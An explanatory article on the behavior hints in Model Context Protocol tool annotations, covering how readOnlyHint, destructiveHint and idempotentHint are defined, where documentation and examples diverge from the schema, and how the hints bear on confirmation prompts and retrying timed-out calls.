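# Behavior hints in Model Context Protocol tool annotations

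## What MCP tools are and where the hints sit

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use tools, which are functions that other people have written. Someone who runs a calendar service or a code repository can add a small program that offers tools for it, and any application that supports MCP can then let its language model look up an appointment or open a bug report there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first revision of the standard in November 2024. Since the revision of 26 March 2025, a tool's developer has been able to attach four yes/no claims about what it does: whether it only reads, whether it may delete or overwrite something, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and whether it deals with an open-ended outside world such as the web. MCP calls these claims *hints*, and the protocol does not check or enforce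 them.

A *server* is a program that offers functions, called *tools*, over MCP. The *host* is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or code editor. It runs the model and determines whether to prompt the user before a tool call. Inside the host, a *client* handles the MCP traffic with one server. The specification addresses its rules on hints to clients, although the host prompts the user.

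### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a weather server to a chat application and asks whether to pack an umbrella for New York. The *Tools* page in the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol shows the messages for an almost identical case. The messages are in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a definition of every tool available to that client. The client receives each definition whole, hints included. The model has seen nothing yet, and the user sees whatever the host displays.
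2. The host gives the model the user's question together with the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York" as the location. The server takes no part in this step and does not see the conversation.
3. The host either lets the call through or shows a confirmation prompt, a question that blocks the call until the user allows or denies it. If the call goes ahead, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments. Apart from technical details such as the protocol version, that is all the server receives.
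4. The server does its work and returns a result, here a line of text with the temperature and the cloud cover. The host passes the result to the model, which writes the answer.

The model can copy parts of the conversation, including private ones, into the arguments in step 2. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol specification therefore also recommends that clients show the user the arguments before sending the call.

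In step 4, the host has access to the request and the result, but not to what the server does in between. A result consists of content, an optional structured version of that content and an error flag, with no standard field for what the tool changed. If `get_weather` also added the location to an advertising profile, the messages could look the same. So when the host decides in step 3 whether to interrupt the user, its only information about the tool's behavior comes from the server's own definition, unless the host's makers have investigated that server separately.

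A tool's definition is meant for both the model and the software around it. According to comments in the Model Context Protocol schema, the formal list of message types, clients can use a tool's description to improve the model's understanding, while the hints are properties "describing a Tool to clients". The hints are therefore mainly for the software. A host may also show them to the model, but the schema doesn't require it.

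### A tool definition with all four hints

None of the sample tool definitions on the specification's tools page includes any hints, which can't help adoption among server authors who start by copying a sample. An invented definition for a server that manages one project folder could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "title": "Delete file",
  "description": "Permanently delete one file from the project folder.",
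  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Path of the file, relative to the project folder"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "title": "Delete file",
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

- `name` is the identifier that the model and the client use to call the tool, and it should be unique within the server.
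- `title` is the name that the host displays to people.
- `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does.
- `inputSchema` sets out the arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the shape of data; this tool needs one piece of text, the path.
- `annotations` is the optional object that holds the hints, and MCP's name for its contents is *tool annotations*.
- `annotations.title` is an older place for the display name.
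- `readOnlyHint` is false because the tool modifies its environment, in this case the folder.
- `destructiveHint` is true because the tool deletes something, where a milder tool would only add.
- `idempotentHint` is true because a second call with the same path finds nothing left to delete.
- `openWorldHint` is false because the tool deals only with this one folder.

A server may also supply icons, a schema for the tool's output and a `_meta` field for custom data. It may leave out any hint, and the client is then to assume a pessimistic default. Content items in a tool's result can also have an object called `annotations`, which records the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last modification. This object is unrelated to the four hints.

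The hints are static metadata. The server sends them with the tool's definition, before any call, and the same values apply to every call that follows. `delete_file` has the same hints whether it removes a scratch file or the only copy of a thesis. A tool that runs any database query the model writes must use one set of values for both harmless and harmful queries.

The hint values can also be slightly out of date when a client calls a tool. Since July 2026, the server attaches a lifetime to its tool list. The sample response on the tools page sets it to 300,000 milliseconds, so a client may reuse the same definitions for five minutes. A server can notify subscribed clients when its tool list changes, and they then fetch the list again. It cannot attach any of the four hints to a single call or to a result. The Tool Annotations Interest Group, a forum of MCP contributors who advise on this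 part of the protocol, includes hints on individual calls and on results among the open questions in its charter.

Under the July 2026 revision, a server can also respond to a particular call by requesting more input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, who wants to use this to have users confirm a query that would delete data. The server has to ask for this confirmation, and can do so only after the call arrives, whereas the hints are meant to inform the host's decision before the call is sent.

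### The decision that the hints serve

That decision is older than the hints. The first revision of the Model Context Protocol specification already recommended keeping, at all times, "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". The sentence appears unchanged in the draft of November 2026. The surrounding text more specifically recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, show a visible sign when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts.

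All of this is specified as SHOULD, which in standards language means that an implementer may depart from it for a good reason. The same page lets applications choose how to involve the user. A host that runs tools without asking anyone can therefore still conform to the protocol.

The specification also leaves open how often to ask the user for confirmation. One passage calls for applications to present prompts "for operations", without qualification, while the security section says clients should prompt on "sensitive operations". A user who has to approve forty file reads to get one summary will probably stop reading the prompts and then approve a deletion without noticing it. But to ask only about sensitive operations, a host has to know which ones they are, and in the first revision a tool definition contained only a name, a description and an input schema. The host's developers could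 guess from the wording or keep their own list of tools.

The hints put that information in a form software can read. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) write that the first three hints are mostly for deciding whether the client should ask for confirmation before it calls the tool. The open-world hint is relevant to that decision too, but it matters as much after the call, when the output comes back.

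### Where the object came from and how it has changed

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal, pull request 185 in the specification's public repository. Reviewers asked how a client could use claims it cannot trust, but the revision of 26 March 2025 still included the annotations object. The table tracks the object through later revisions and omits unrelated changes to the tool definition.

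| Revision | Tool definition | Annotations object |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | `name`, `description`, `inputSchema` | does not exist |
| 26 March 2025 | gains `annotations` | `title` and the four hints |
| 18 June 2025 | gains its own `title` | same fields |
| 25 November 2025 | gains `execution` | same fields |
| 28 July 2026 | loses `execution` | same fields |
| Draft, November 2026 | keeps `annotations` | no sign of a change |

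The object also includes `title`, a display name that doesn't describe the tool's behavior. In March 2025, a tool definition had no other field for a display name, and hosts that wanted to show one fell back on the raw identifier, such as `delete_file`. According to the blog post, `title` could be included because a display name has no trust implications, and the worst a dishonest server can do with it is give a tool a bad label.

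That seems a little generous. A server could title a deletion tool "Tidy up folder", and the person who is supposed to catch the deletion would read that title in the confirmation prompt. The schema is more careful than the blog, because its warning that hints may misdescribe a tool explicitly covers `title`.

The revision of 18 June 2025 gave tools a `title` field alongside `name`. According to the *ToolAnnotations* page for MCP's official PHP library, `annotations.title` is now deprecated for display and stays for backward compatibility. A client that finds several names should show the tool's own `title` first, then `annotations.title`, then `name`. To support older clients, a server author can fill in both titles, as in the example above.

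The information in the `execution` field nearly became a hint. In October 2025, *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025) proposed a way to start a long job, such as an hours-long molecular analysis, and collect its result later. The client then needs to know which tools can run this way, so contributors proposed an annotation called `taskHint`. The maintainers put the information in a separate `execution` field instead because, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, they felt that metadata about execution isn't really a hint about behavior.

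The distinction is fairly sound. Bansal and Chang point out that a tool call performs the same operation whether or not the client runs it as a task. Running it as a task changes only how the client fetches the result, while the four hints concern the operation itself. The two also differ in what happens when a client ignores them. The field's one setting, `taskSupport`, could be "forbidden", "optional" or "required", and a client that ignored "required" would be making a call the tool did not support. A client that ignores `destructiveHint` can still make a valid call, and a call that deletes a file will delete it whether or not the client reads the hint.

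The separation also made a later change easier. In July 2026 the maintainers moved tasks out of the core protocol into an optional extension, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page. In Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* module, which the maintainers generated from the new schema, the Python data types for tools no longer have an `execution` field but still have `annotations`, with the same order of precedence for names. The revision's long list of changes includes the removal of sessions and of the opening handshake between client and server, but has no entry for tool annotations.

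The draft that followed still defines `annotations` as optional properties that describe tool behavior. According to a late November 2026 copy of the Interest Group's charter, the existing set consists of the same four hints, and six open Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs, the formal route for changing MCP) would alter or extend the annotations. As of December 2026, the object therefore has the same five fields it had in March 2025, although one is no longer needed.

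## What the read-only and destructive hints say

A host that prompts the user before a deletion but not before a file read relies mostly on `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. The schema explains each hint in a line or two. That is enough to classify many tools, such as one that lists files (read-only) or one that wipes a disk (destructive). It is not enough for tools such as `send_email`, which deletes nothing but has an effect that nobody can undo.

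### The wording in the schema

According to the schema, `readOnlyHint: true` means that the tool "does not modify its environment". `destructiveHint: true` means that the tool "may perform destructive updates to its environment", while `false` means that it "performs only additive updates". `destructiveHint` is meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false.

`readOnlyHint: true` is a claim that no call to the tool modifies its environment. `destructiveHint: true` means only that the tool may make destructive updates, while `destructiveHint: false` is a claim that no call makes them. The values that could spare the user a prompt are therefore `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false`, and a single counterexample makes either one wrong.

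The condition in parentheses makes sense, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. It matters in practice because `destructiveHint` defaults to true. IBM's *Tool Annotations*, a documentation page for its MCP gateway ContextForge, has a sample tool called `get-user-info` whose only hint is `readOnlyHint: true`. A client that applied the default without checking the condition would treat this lookup as destructive.

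The documentation for the official programming libraries doesn't always include the condition. The Model Context Protocol documentation for PHP gives it for `idempotentHint` but not for `destructiveHint`. The C# page, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, softens it by calling `destructiveHint` "most relevant" when the tool modifies its environment. Under the schema, the hint has no meaning on a read-only tool, but a developer who reads only the C# page could reasonably conclude that it keeps some weaker meaning there.

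The schema doesn't define "environment", "destructive" or "additive", so the meaning of the last two has to come mostly from the contrast between them. Dumbris, in *MCP Tool Annotations*, describes destructive updates as deleting and overwriting, and additive updates as creating and appending. That suggests a literal test of whether everything that was there before the call is still there, unchanged, afterward. If it is for every possible call, `destructiveHint` is false. Otherwise it is true, even for updates that fit neither word well, because false requires the updates to be *only* additive. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone can undo the change or whether the change hurts anyone.

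### Reads that also write

Suppose a tool looks up a customer's address, and its server logs the time and the customer number. If the log is part of the tool's environment, `readOnlyHint` must be false. The C# page is stricter than the schema. On that page, read-only tools have no side effects "beyond computational resource usage" and don't create, update or delete data "in any system", which would seem to rule out a log. But servers routinely keep logs, so if logging disqualified a tool, hardly any would be read-only and a host could let almost nothing through. It is more sensible to read "environment" as the things the tool is meant to work with, here the customer records, although the schema doesn't state this.

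HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, has a more developed answer to the same problem. It classes some request methods as *safe*, including GET, which fetches a page. RFC 9110, the current standard for the meaning of HTTP messages (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. The server may still produce side effects. For example, it may record each request in an access log, which the standard treats as compatible with safety even though a full log disk could crash the server. The client didn't ask for that effect, so it isn't accountable for it. Because of this distinction, search engines can crawl the web and browsers can load pages in advance on the assumption that this won't cause harm. A host does something similar when it runs a tool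 without asking the user.

By that standard, the log line is fine, and a cache, where a program keeps copies of data for faster access, usually would be too. IBM's page sets `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: false` for an example tool that reads configuration but may modify a cache. This is defensible as a literal reading, but it might mean that users are asked to approve looking up a setting. How strict to be also depends on what the client does with the hint. According to Dumbris, the coding tool Claude Code uses `readOnlyHint` to decide which calls can run at the same time, so a shared cache could matter there even if no user would care about it.

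A tool that fetches an email and marks it as read is harder to classify. As with the log, the user didn't ask for the change. But the unread mark is part of the user's mailbox, and some people use it to track what they still have to do, so they may forget to pay an invoice that no longer shows up in bold. The tool modifies its environment in any normal sense, so `readOnlyHint` should be false.

`destructiveHint` is meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, as it is for a mail reader that marks messages as read. Changing "unread" to "read" replaces an old value without adding anything, so an author who applied the hints literally would give the mail reader the same two values as `delete_file`. It is better to change the tool. IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail, has a variant of its fetch command that leaves messages marked as unread, and a tool that uses this variant can accurately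 have `readOnlyHint` set to true.

If a service sells 100 company lookups a month, each call uses up one of the customer's lookups but changes no company record. The C# page's exception for computational resources may or may not cover this, since a paid allowance is closer to money than to processor time. In a similar example in RFC 9110, a request made by clicking an advertisement counts as safe even though it charges an advertising account, but there the advertiser pays rather than the user.

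Most authors would presumably set `readOnlyHint: true` for the lookup, which seems right for a single call. But a model working through a list of 100 companies could then use up the month's allowance without a confirmation prompt. Setting the hint to false would wrongly suggest that the tool alters data, and none of the four hints covers cost.

A database tool that accepts any SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, is easier to classify. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes one for BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. The sample queries insert rows, delete rows and drop tables, and the tool accepts any other query that BigQuery supports. The hints apply to the tool rather than to each call, so `readOnlyHint` is false and `destructiveHint` is true because the tool can drop a table. These values greatly overstate the danger of a query that only reads data.

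RFC 9110 addresses the same problem on the web, where a parameter in an address such as `page?do=delete` selects the action. It requires the page's owner to disable the deletion when the request uses a safe method. The MCP equivalent would be to offer two tools, one of which queries the database through a read-only account. `readOnlyHint: true` is then accurate for that tool because the database rejects anything but reads. The hint still doesn't guarantee safety, since a tool can send private data out in a request without modifying anything.

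### Additions that nobody can take back

Sending an email adds a message to the recipient's inbox, and usually a copy to the sender's own folder, without changing or deleting anything already there. By the literal test, `destructiveHint` is therefore false. The Model Context Protocol blog post also advises server authors to set the hint to false for additive operations. Yet the sender can't retrieve the message, even if it discloses confidential data such as the company payroll.

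The hint defaults to true, so if the author leaves it out, a host that acts on it will show a warning before the email goes out. An author who reads the schema carefully and follows it will remove that warning, which is a slightly perverse result.

Publishing a secret works the same way but can do more harm. A tool that posts an access key to a public web page only adds text. The key's owner can delete the page an hour later, but has to assume that somebody has copied the key. The owner can still cancel the key to make any copies worthless, but there is no way to cancel a medical record. The distinction between additive and destructive is about losing data, while the harm here comes from other people having it.

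Whether a bank transfer is destructive depends on where one draws the boundary of the environment. In a ledger, a transfer is additive because it adds a debit and a credit, and bookkeepers correct mistakes with further entries instead of erasing the old ones. In a simpler system that stores each balance as a single number, the same transfer replaces two numbers and is destructive. The same amount of money leaves the customer's account in both systems. Most tool authors would probably set the hint to true, which fits the danger, but they would be relying on common sense more than on the schema.

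Strictly speaking, overwriting a field is destructive because the old value is lost. How much that matters depends on the value. A project's former name is easy to remember and retype, but a patient's previous dose may not be recorded anywhere else. `destructiveHint: true` fits overwriting the dose but overstates the harm of overwriting the name. If a wiki keeps every earlier revision, an edit adds a new revision and leaves the old ones in place, so one could also call the edit additive.

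Under a strict reading, `destructiveHint` is true for a tool that moves a file to the trash, because the folder loses an item and so the update isn't only additive. An author could set it to false by treating the whole disk, including the trash, as the environment, since the file is still there. This more lenient reading is closer to the actual danger in this case, because the file's contents are intact and the user can restore it until the trash is emptied automatically.

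### How the meaning shifts in other documentation

Many developers will learn about the hints from their toolkit's documentation, which often paraphrases them. IBM describes `destructiveHint` as a warning that a tool may cause "irreversible changes". PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module*, written for users of an AI agent framework, refers to "destructive/irreversible effects". This small difference in wording changes most of the answers above.

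| Action | Destructive by the schema's wording? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | No | Yes |
| Make a bank transfer | Depends on what counts as the environment | Usually, unless the recipient cooperates |
| Overwrite a field | Yes | Only if no copy of the old value survives |
| Move a file to the trash | Yes, read strictly | No, until the trash empties |
| Publish a secret | No | Yes |

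Three of the five answers are reversed. "Irreversible" arguably describes what users want to be warned about better than the original does, but a client can't tell which meaning a server's developer intended. `destructiveHint: false` might mean that a tool never overwrites anything, or that it overwrites things that somebody could restore.

Other pages define "destructive" more broadly. Outreach, whose own MCP tools carry the hints, explains in *Tool Annotations* that a value of true means a tool "may modify or destroy data". Member Junction's *MCPToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines it as "can delete/modify data". If modifying data is enough to make a tool destructive, `destructiveHint: true` adds very little to `readOnlyHint: false`.

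The documentation for the Nuxt web framework's MCP toolkit uses a narrower meaning of "destructive" than the schema does. *Annotations & input examples* gives patterns for common kinds of tool. Its delete pattern marks the tool as destructive and idempotent, since deleting something twice has the same effect as deleting it once. Its update pattern sets `destructiveHint: false`. But an update that replaces an old address with a new one isn't additive, so under the schema the value should be true.

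The comment above the update pattern explains why updates are idempotent, but not why the destructive hint is false. Perhaps the value follows from the page's definition, which uses the phrase "destructive operations like deleting data" and makes an overwrite look mild by comparison. A developer who copies the pattern into a tool for editing customer records in effect promises that the tool never replaces anything. A client that trusts the server may then skip the confirmation prompt.

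### How far careful readers agree

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts destructive tools in MCP's official registry of servers. It defines a tool as destructive if at least one possible call could send a message, transfer money, run any command it is given, or delete or overwrite data beyond recovery. This definition drops the schema's contrast with "additive" and puts an email tool in the same class as a deletion tool. The paper mentions tools that "wrongly declare" `destructiveHint` as false, but some of those declarations could be correct under the schema.

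Two language models from different families then classified 366 tools independently, using a written coding guide and with access to the servers' source code. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of the tools, with a κ of 0.70, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on a little over 60% of the tools. A third model settled the remaining 11%, or roughly 40 tools, by rereading the code.

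The same two models also classified what kind of confirmation, if any, each server required, and agreed on 95% of tools (κ = 0.93). They could evidently read the code consistently, which suggests that the concept of destructiveness caused the trouble, although confirmation code may simply be easier to recognize.

Two human annotators checked a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' labels, and settled each of their labels by discussion. They were sure about destructiveness for 56 tools and matched the models' final label on 51 of those. In all five mismatches, the models had labeled a tool destructive, but the annotators judged its action reversible or harmless. Yao and colleagues give the example of renaming a project. They calculate that removing such actions at the rates found in the audit would reduce the number of tools they had counted as destructive by about 12%.

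The coding guide supports both answers on the rename. It lists overwriting among the things that make a tool destructive, which fits the models' label because renaming a project overwrites the old name. But it also specifies in parentheses an effect outside the conversation "that is hard to undo", which fits the annotators' judgment because changing the name back is usually easy. The models were right under the schema's wording, since a rename isn't additive, but the annotators were closer to what a user would want to hear about.

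Sixty tools is a small sample. The 366 weren't typical because a rule-based filter had selected them as possibly destructive, so few of them were obviously read-only. Agreement across all tools would probably be higher. On the other hand, the models had a page of instructions with examples, while a server author who goes by the schema has two sentences and a note in parentheses.

### The case for a separate reversibility hint

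One option is to add another hint and leave `destructiveHint` unchanged. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports that Discussion 2382 in the specification's repository proposes a `reversibleHint` for effects that someone can undo, along with hints for access to private data and for sending data out. Dumbris, whose post also promotes the MCPProxy product, gives the example of moving a file to the trash as opposed to deleting it permanently. He calls the new hint orthogonal to `destructiveHint`, meaning that either can be true or false regardless of the other.

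The hard cases support his point. On the strict reading, moving a file to the trash and permanently deleting it are both destructive, but only the permanent deletion is irreversible. Sending an email and saving a new draft are both additive, but only the email is irreversible. A host with only `destructiveHint` can't distinguish the two actions in either pair.

A new hint is usually expected to change what a client does. The Model Context Protocol blog post makes this the first test for any proposal and says that all four existing hints pass. For example, `readOnlyHint: true` can let a client skip the confirmation dialog, and `destructiveHint: true` can make it show a warning. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of what became SEP-1984, a wider proposal for new annotations, because he couldn't see exactly how a client would act differently when it received them.

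`reversibleHint` seems to solve this problem. A client could prompt before irreversible actions and let reversible ones through, perhaps with a notice afterwards. It would then prompt before sending the email but not before moving something to the trash, which is the opposite of what happens under a literal reading of `destructiveHint`.

The proposal is less convincing on precision. "Reversible" could mean that the user, the server's operator or the bank can undo the action, and only for a limited time. A trash folder may empty itself after 30 days. Some mail programs delay a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, which would make `send_email` reversible for those few seconds. The proposed hint also doesn't identify the tool that would undo the change, so a client couldn't use it to offer an undo button. A second yes/no value might well shift the disagreement from the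 meaning of "destructive" to the meaning of "reversible".

A developer can test the idea without changing the protocol. The blog post suggests trying new metadata in a tool's `_meta` field, under a key that includes the developer's own domain name, before writing a formal proposal. A company that runs both the server and the client could mark its irreversible tools this way now. But other companies' clients, which a general-purpose server needs to reach, won't read a key they weren't built to recognize.

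It is unclear whether SEP-1984 would solve the reversibility problem. The March 2026 blog post lists it as a draft titled "Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX", and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, also lists it as a draft. Neither summarizes it or connects it with reversibility, and both MCPProxy and Dumbris attribute `reversibleHint` to Discussion 2382. The November 2026 specification draft has no reversibility hint.

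For now, the developer of a `send_email` tool has to choose between following the schema, which calls for `destructiveHint: false`, and setting the hint to `true` so that the user gets a warning. IBM recommends `true` whenever a developer is uncertain. That is probably the better choice for an email tool, because a wrong `true` causes at most an unnecessary prompt, while a technically correct `false` could let the payroll go out without a warning.

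## What the idempotent hint says and why repetition matters

`idempotentHint` is the server's claim about whether repeating a tool call has any additional effect. This matters when a call gets no response and someone has to decide whether to send it again. A second `send_email` call might deliver a message that got lost, or deliver the same message twice.

### The definition

A tool is *idempotent* if calling it repeatedly with the same arguments has "no additional effect on its environment", in the wording of Model Context Protocol's official C# library. As with `readOnlyHint: true`, a single counterexample makes `idempotentHint: true` wrong. *Phantom.Tool.Annotation*, a reference page for the Phantom MCP library, notes that the hint, like `destructiveHint`, is meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false.

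`idempotentHint: true` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the tool's environment, even if the returned result differs. For example, the first call to `delete_file` returns a success message, while the second probably returns an error because the file is gone. The hint is still correct because the folder is in the same state after both calls. The hint should be false for a tool that adds a line to a file, because the file grows with each call even if the tool returns "OK" every time.

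Idempotence is also different from determinism. A deterministic tool always has the same effect when it starts from the same situation. Raising a counter by one is deterministic but not idempotent, because two calls raise it by two. Now suppose a tool gives an employee any free desk, unless they already have one. It is idempotent because a second call does nothing, even though the first call's result is unpredictable. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list the two as separate properties of an operation and point out that determinism alone doesn't make repetition safe. They also note that some tools run a language model. If such a tool writes and posts a reply to a customer, a repeated call may post a second reply that contradicts the first, which is arguably worse than a duplicate.

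An idempotent call can still do harm. Deleting the only copy of a thesis is idempotent because a second call changes nothing further. The Model Context Protocol blog post paraphrases the hint as "Can you safely call it again with the same arguments?", which is accurate as long as "safely" means "with no more damage than calling it once".

A tool that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but one that raises it by two degrees isn't, although a user may want either for the same reason. Side effects make some tools harder to classify. Suppose a tool sets a task's status to "done" and emails the team each time. The status is the same after two calls, but the team has two emails, so the hint should be false. The server's developer could make the tool idempotent by sending the email only when the status changes.

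A tool that records when a task was last modified updates that time on every call. Under a strict reading of the hint, this is an additional effect. But RFC 9110 defines idempotence, like safety, by the effect the user requested, so a request can still be idempotent if the server, for example, adds to a revision history each time. The same reading seems sensible for MCP, unless people rely on the modification time, for example to see which tasks are active.

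Developers who copy examples may get this wrong. Unlike Nuxt, IBM marks its deletion example, `delete-file`, as not idempotent. It also marks `create-user` as idempotent. Both values are unexpected, but they could be right for particular tools. For example, `create-user` might do nothing if the username already exists. But the samples have no descriptions to explain the values, and a developer who copies the `create-user` value into an ordinary sign-up tool would be claiming that repeated calls can't create duplicate accounts.

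PraisonAI's library infers the hint from the tool's name, treating words such as "set", "update" and "configure" as signs of idempotence. That works for `config.set` but would presumably fail for an `update_stock` tool that subtracts the number of items sold.

### How idempotent and destructive combine

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are independent of each other, and every combination of the two occurs in ordinary software.

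| | Idempotent | Not idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| **Destructive** | Delete the record with ID 4711 | Remove the newest item from a list |
| **Additive** | Create a folder if it doesn't exist yet | Append a row to a table |

Deleting record 4711 a second time does no further harm, even if the first deletion was a mistake. Repeating a call that removes the newest item is riskier, because a different item is the newest after the first call. The second call then deletes an item that neither the user nor the model selected.

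The same contrast exists among additive tools. Repeating "append a row" adds a duplicate, which somebody can usually find and remove, while repeating "create a folder if it doesn't exist yet" changes nothing. So a client can't use `destructiveHint` to decide whether it can repeat a call, because that would rule out the harmless repeat of the first deletion and allow the duplicate row.

### What HTTP methods can and cannot tell a server author

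HTTP distinguished idempotent requests from others long before MCP did. RFC 9110 classes the read-only methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as idempotent, along with PUT, which replaces a resource, and DELETE. The standard distinguishes them because a client such as a browser can repeat an idempotent request automatically if the connection breaks before the response arrives. The client should not automatically repeat other requests unless it can tell that the repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect.

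Many MCP tools are thin wrappers around web APIs, so one way to set their hints is to derive them from the HTTP method. rmcp-openapi's *Add support for standard MCP tool annotations* is a plan to do this for a Rust library that turns descriptions of web APIs into MCP tools. The mapping below treats HEAD and OPTIONS like GET.

| HTTP method | Usual purpose | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` |
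|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch | true | false | true |
| POST | Create or submit | false | false | false |
| PUT | Replace | false | true | true |
| PATCH | Change in part | false | true | false |
| DELETE | Delete | false | true | true |

The rmcp-openapi library's test plan omits the hints for unrecognized methods, which is better than guessing because the client then uses the cautious defaults.

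The mapping is reliable only if the API follows the defaults of its HTTP methods. API Evangelist (2026) objects that real APIs constantly deviate from these defaults, and that the method helps to separate reads from writes but doesn't help with the other hints. If a PUT request sets a status and also sends an email each time, the mapping would wrongly label the tool idempotent. It would also label a POST request additive even if the request deletes old records. The mapping can also be too cautious, for example when a payment service uses POST but recognizes repeated requests.

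The integration company StackOne derives the read-only and destructive hints from a list of each action's effects, but never infers `idempotentHint`, so a developer has to set it by hand. In its documentation, StackOne calls the HTTP method "a poor proxy" once one action involves several steps. This will leave some idempotent tools unmarked, but the client then misses at most a chance to retry, whereas a wrong `true` can lead to a duplicate order.

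Repetition can also be invisible to the client. emcee, another program that puts an MCP server in front of a web API, retries failed requests up to three times by default. These retries happen between the MCP server and the API, so the client's handling of hints doesn't affect them. The option's description doesn't limit retries to idempotent methods. If emcee also retries POST requests, a single tool call could create several records even if the client never retries it.

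### When a call gets no answer

The case for the hint is clearest with a tool that pays an invoice.

1. The client sends the call and starts a timer. Model Context Protocol recommends that implementations always enforce a maximum timeout.
2. The timer runs out. Perhaps the request never reached the server, or the server is still working, or it made the payment and the response got lost on the way back. The client has the same evidence in all three cases, namely none.
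3. The client cancels the call, but this doesn't settle what happened. In the cancellation rules, Model Context Protocol (2026) allows for a server that finishes before the cancellation arrives. If a late response does come in, the client should ignore it, so it may discard the one message that would have answered the question.
4. The client, the model or the user now has to choose. Sending the call again risks paying twice. Leaving it risks not paying at all.

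If the tool is idempotent, resending the call is the right choice whether or not the first attempt went through. Once one attempt succeeds, the supplier has been paid, and further attempts won't pay it again.

The July 2026 revision makes it more important to know whether a call can be repeated safely. Earlier revisions let a client reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. According to the protocol's changelog, this is no longer possible over Streamable HTTP, the standard way to reach a remote server. A broken response stream now loses the request, and clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID".

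Taken literally, the sentence requires a client to repeat payments as well as weather lookups, with no exception for tools whose `idempotentHint` is false. It probably means only that a client wanting to repeat a request can't resume the old one, but the wording is unclear. Because the repeat has a new request ID, the server can't use the ID to recognize it.

In an invented example, an accounting application tries to pay 100 invoices of €800 each, and all 100 calls time out. Sixty of the payments went through and only the responses were lost, while the other 40 did not go through. For simplicity, every later call succeeds.

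| What the application does | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sends all 100 calls again | It pays 60 invoices twice, €48,000 too much |
| Assumes that all 100 payments went through | 40 invoices worth €32,000 remain unpaid |
| Requests 100 refunds in order to start over | Suppliers refund €32,000 they never received |
| Sends all 100 calls again, and the tool is idempotent | It pays every invoice once |

Without an idempotent tool, whether to retry depends on probabilities and costs. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first payment went through, recovering a duplicate costs €10 in staff time, and missing the payment costs a €40 late fee. Retrying then costs 0.6 × €10 = €6 on average and not retrying costs 0.4 × €40 = €16, so the application should retry. If the recipient is a stranger who won't return a duplicate €800 payment, retrying costs 0.6 × €800 = €480 on average, so the application should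 not retry and should ask someone to check. A general-purpose client has no way to get these numbers, but it doesn't need them if the tool is idempotent, because an unnecessary retry won't make a second payment.

It is less certain how much of this the hint's designers had in mind. The documented reason is an entry in the Model Context Protocol blog post of March 2026, in a table of what a client might do with each hint. The entry for `idempotentHint: true` is "Safe to retry on failure". The maintainers wrote that a year after the hint became part of the protocol. Their account of the 2025 debate is about whether clients can use hints they can't trust, and it gives no separate reason for including idempotence. The steps and the payment example above are therefore a reconstruction from how retries work, which matches the blog post's entry and HTTP's long-standing rule.

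The reconstruction fits a little awkwardly with the same post's statement that the first three hints mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call, because a retry decision comes after a call has failed. But the two uses can overlap. If a user has approved an idempotent deletion and the call times out, a client could reasonably treat that approval as covering an identical retry and not ask again.

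### Duplicated, missing and orphaned effects

The first three outcomes in the table correspond to failures that Trofimov and Novikov define more generally. They study workflows, meaning jobs that consist of several tool calls, and look for cases in which every call works as intended but the end result is wrong. Three of the eight anomalies in their catalog come from an unknown outcome:

- **Duplicated effect (A1).** The program repeats a call whose outcome it couldn't confirm, and both attempts take effect.
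- **Missing effect (A2).** The program assumes that an unconfirmed call worked and completes the workflow, but the call had no effect.
- **Orphaned compensation (A3).** The program tries to undo a call, for instance with a refund, without knowing whether there is anything to undo.

Their model separates what happened from what the program has observed. A payment either went through or it didn't, and "unknown" describes only the program's information. When the outcome is unknown, they argue, a program has only three actions that matter for safety: repeat the call, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it. It can also wait, query the service or ask a person, but these cause no new kind of error until one of the three actions follows.

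The definitions exclude cases where a program has confirmation that a payment failed and carries on anyway, because that is a bug in the program that a better tool interface wouldn't have prevented. A blind refund counts as A3 even if the payment had gone through, because the program issued the refund without knowing that. A refund tool that first checks for the payment, and returns the money only if it finds one, avoids the problem.

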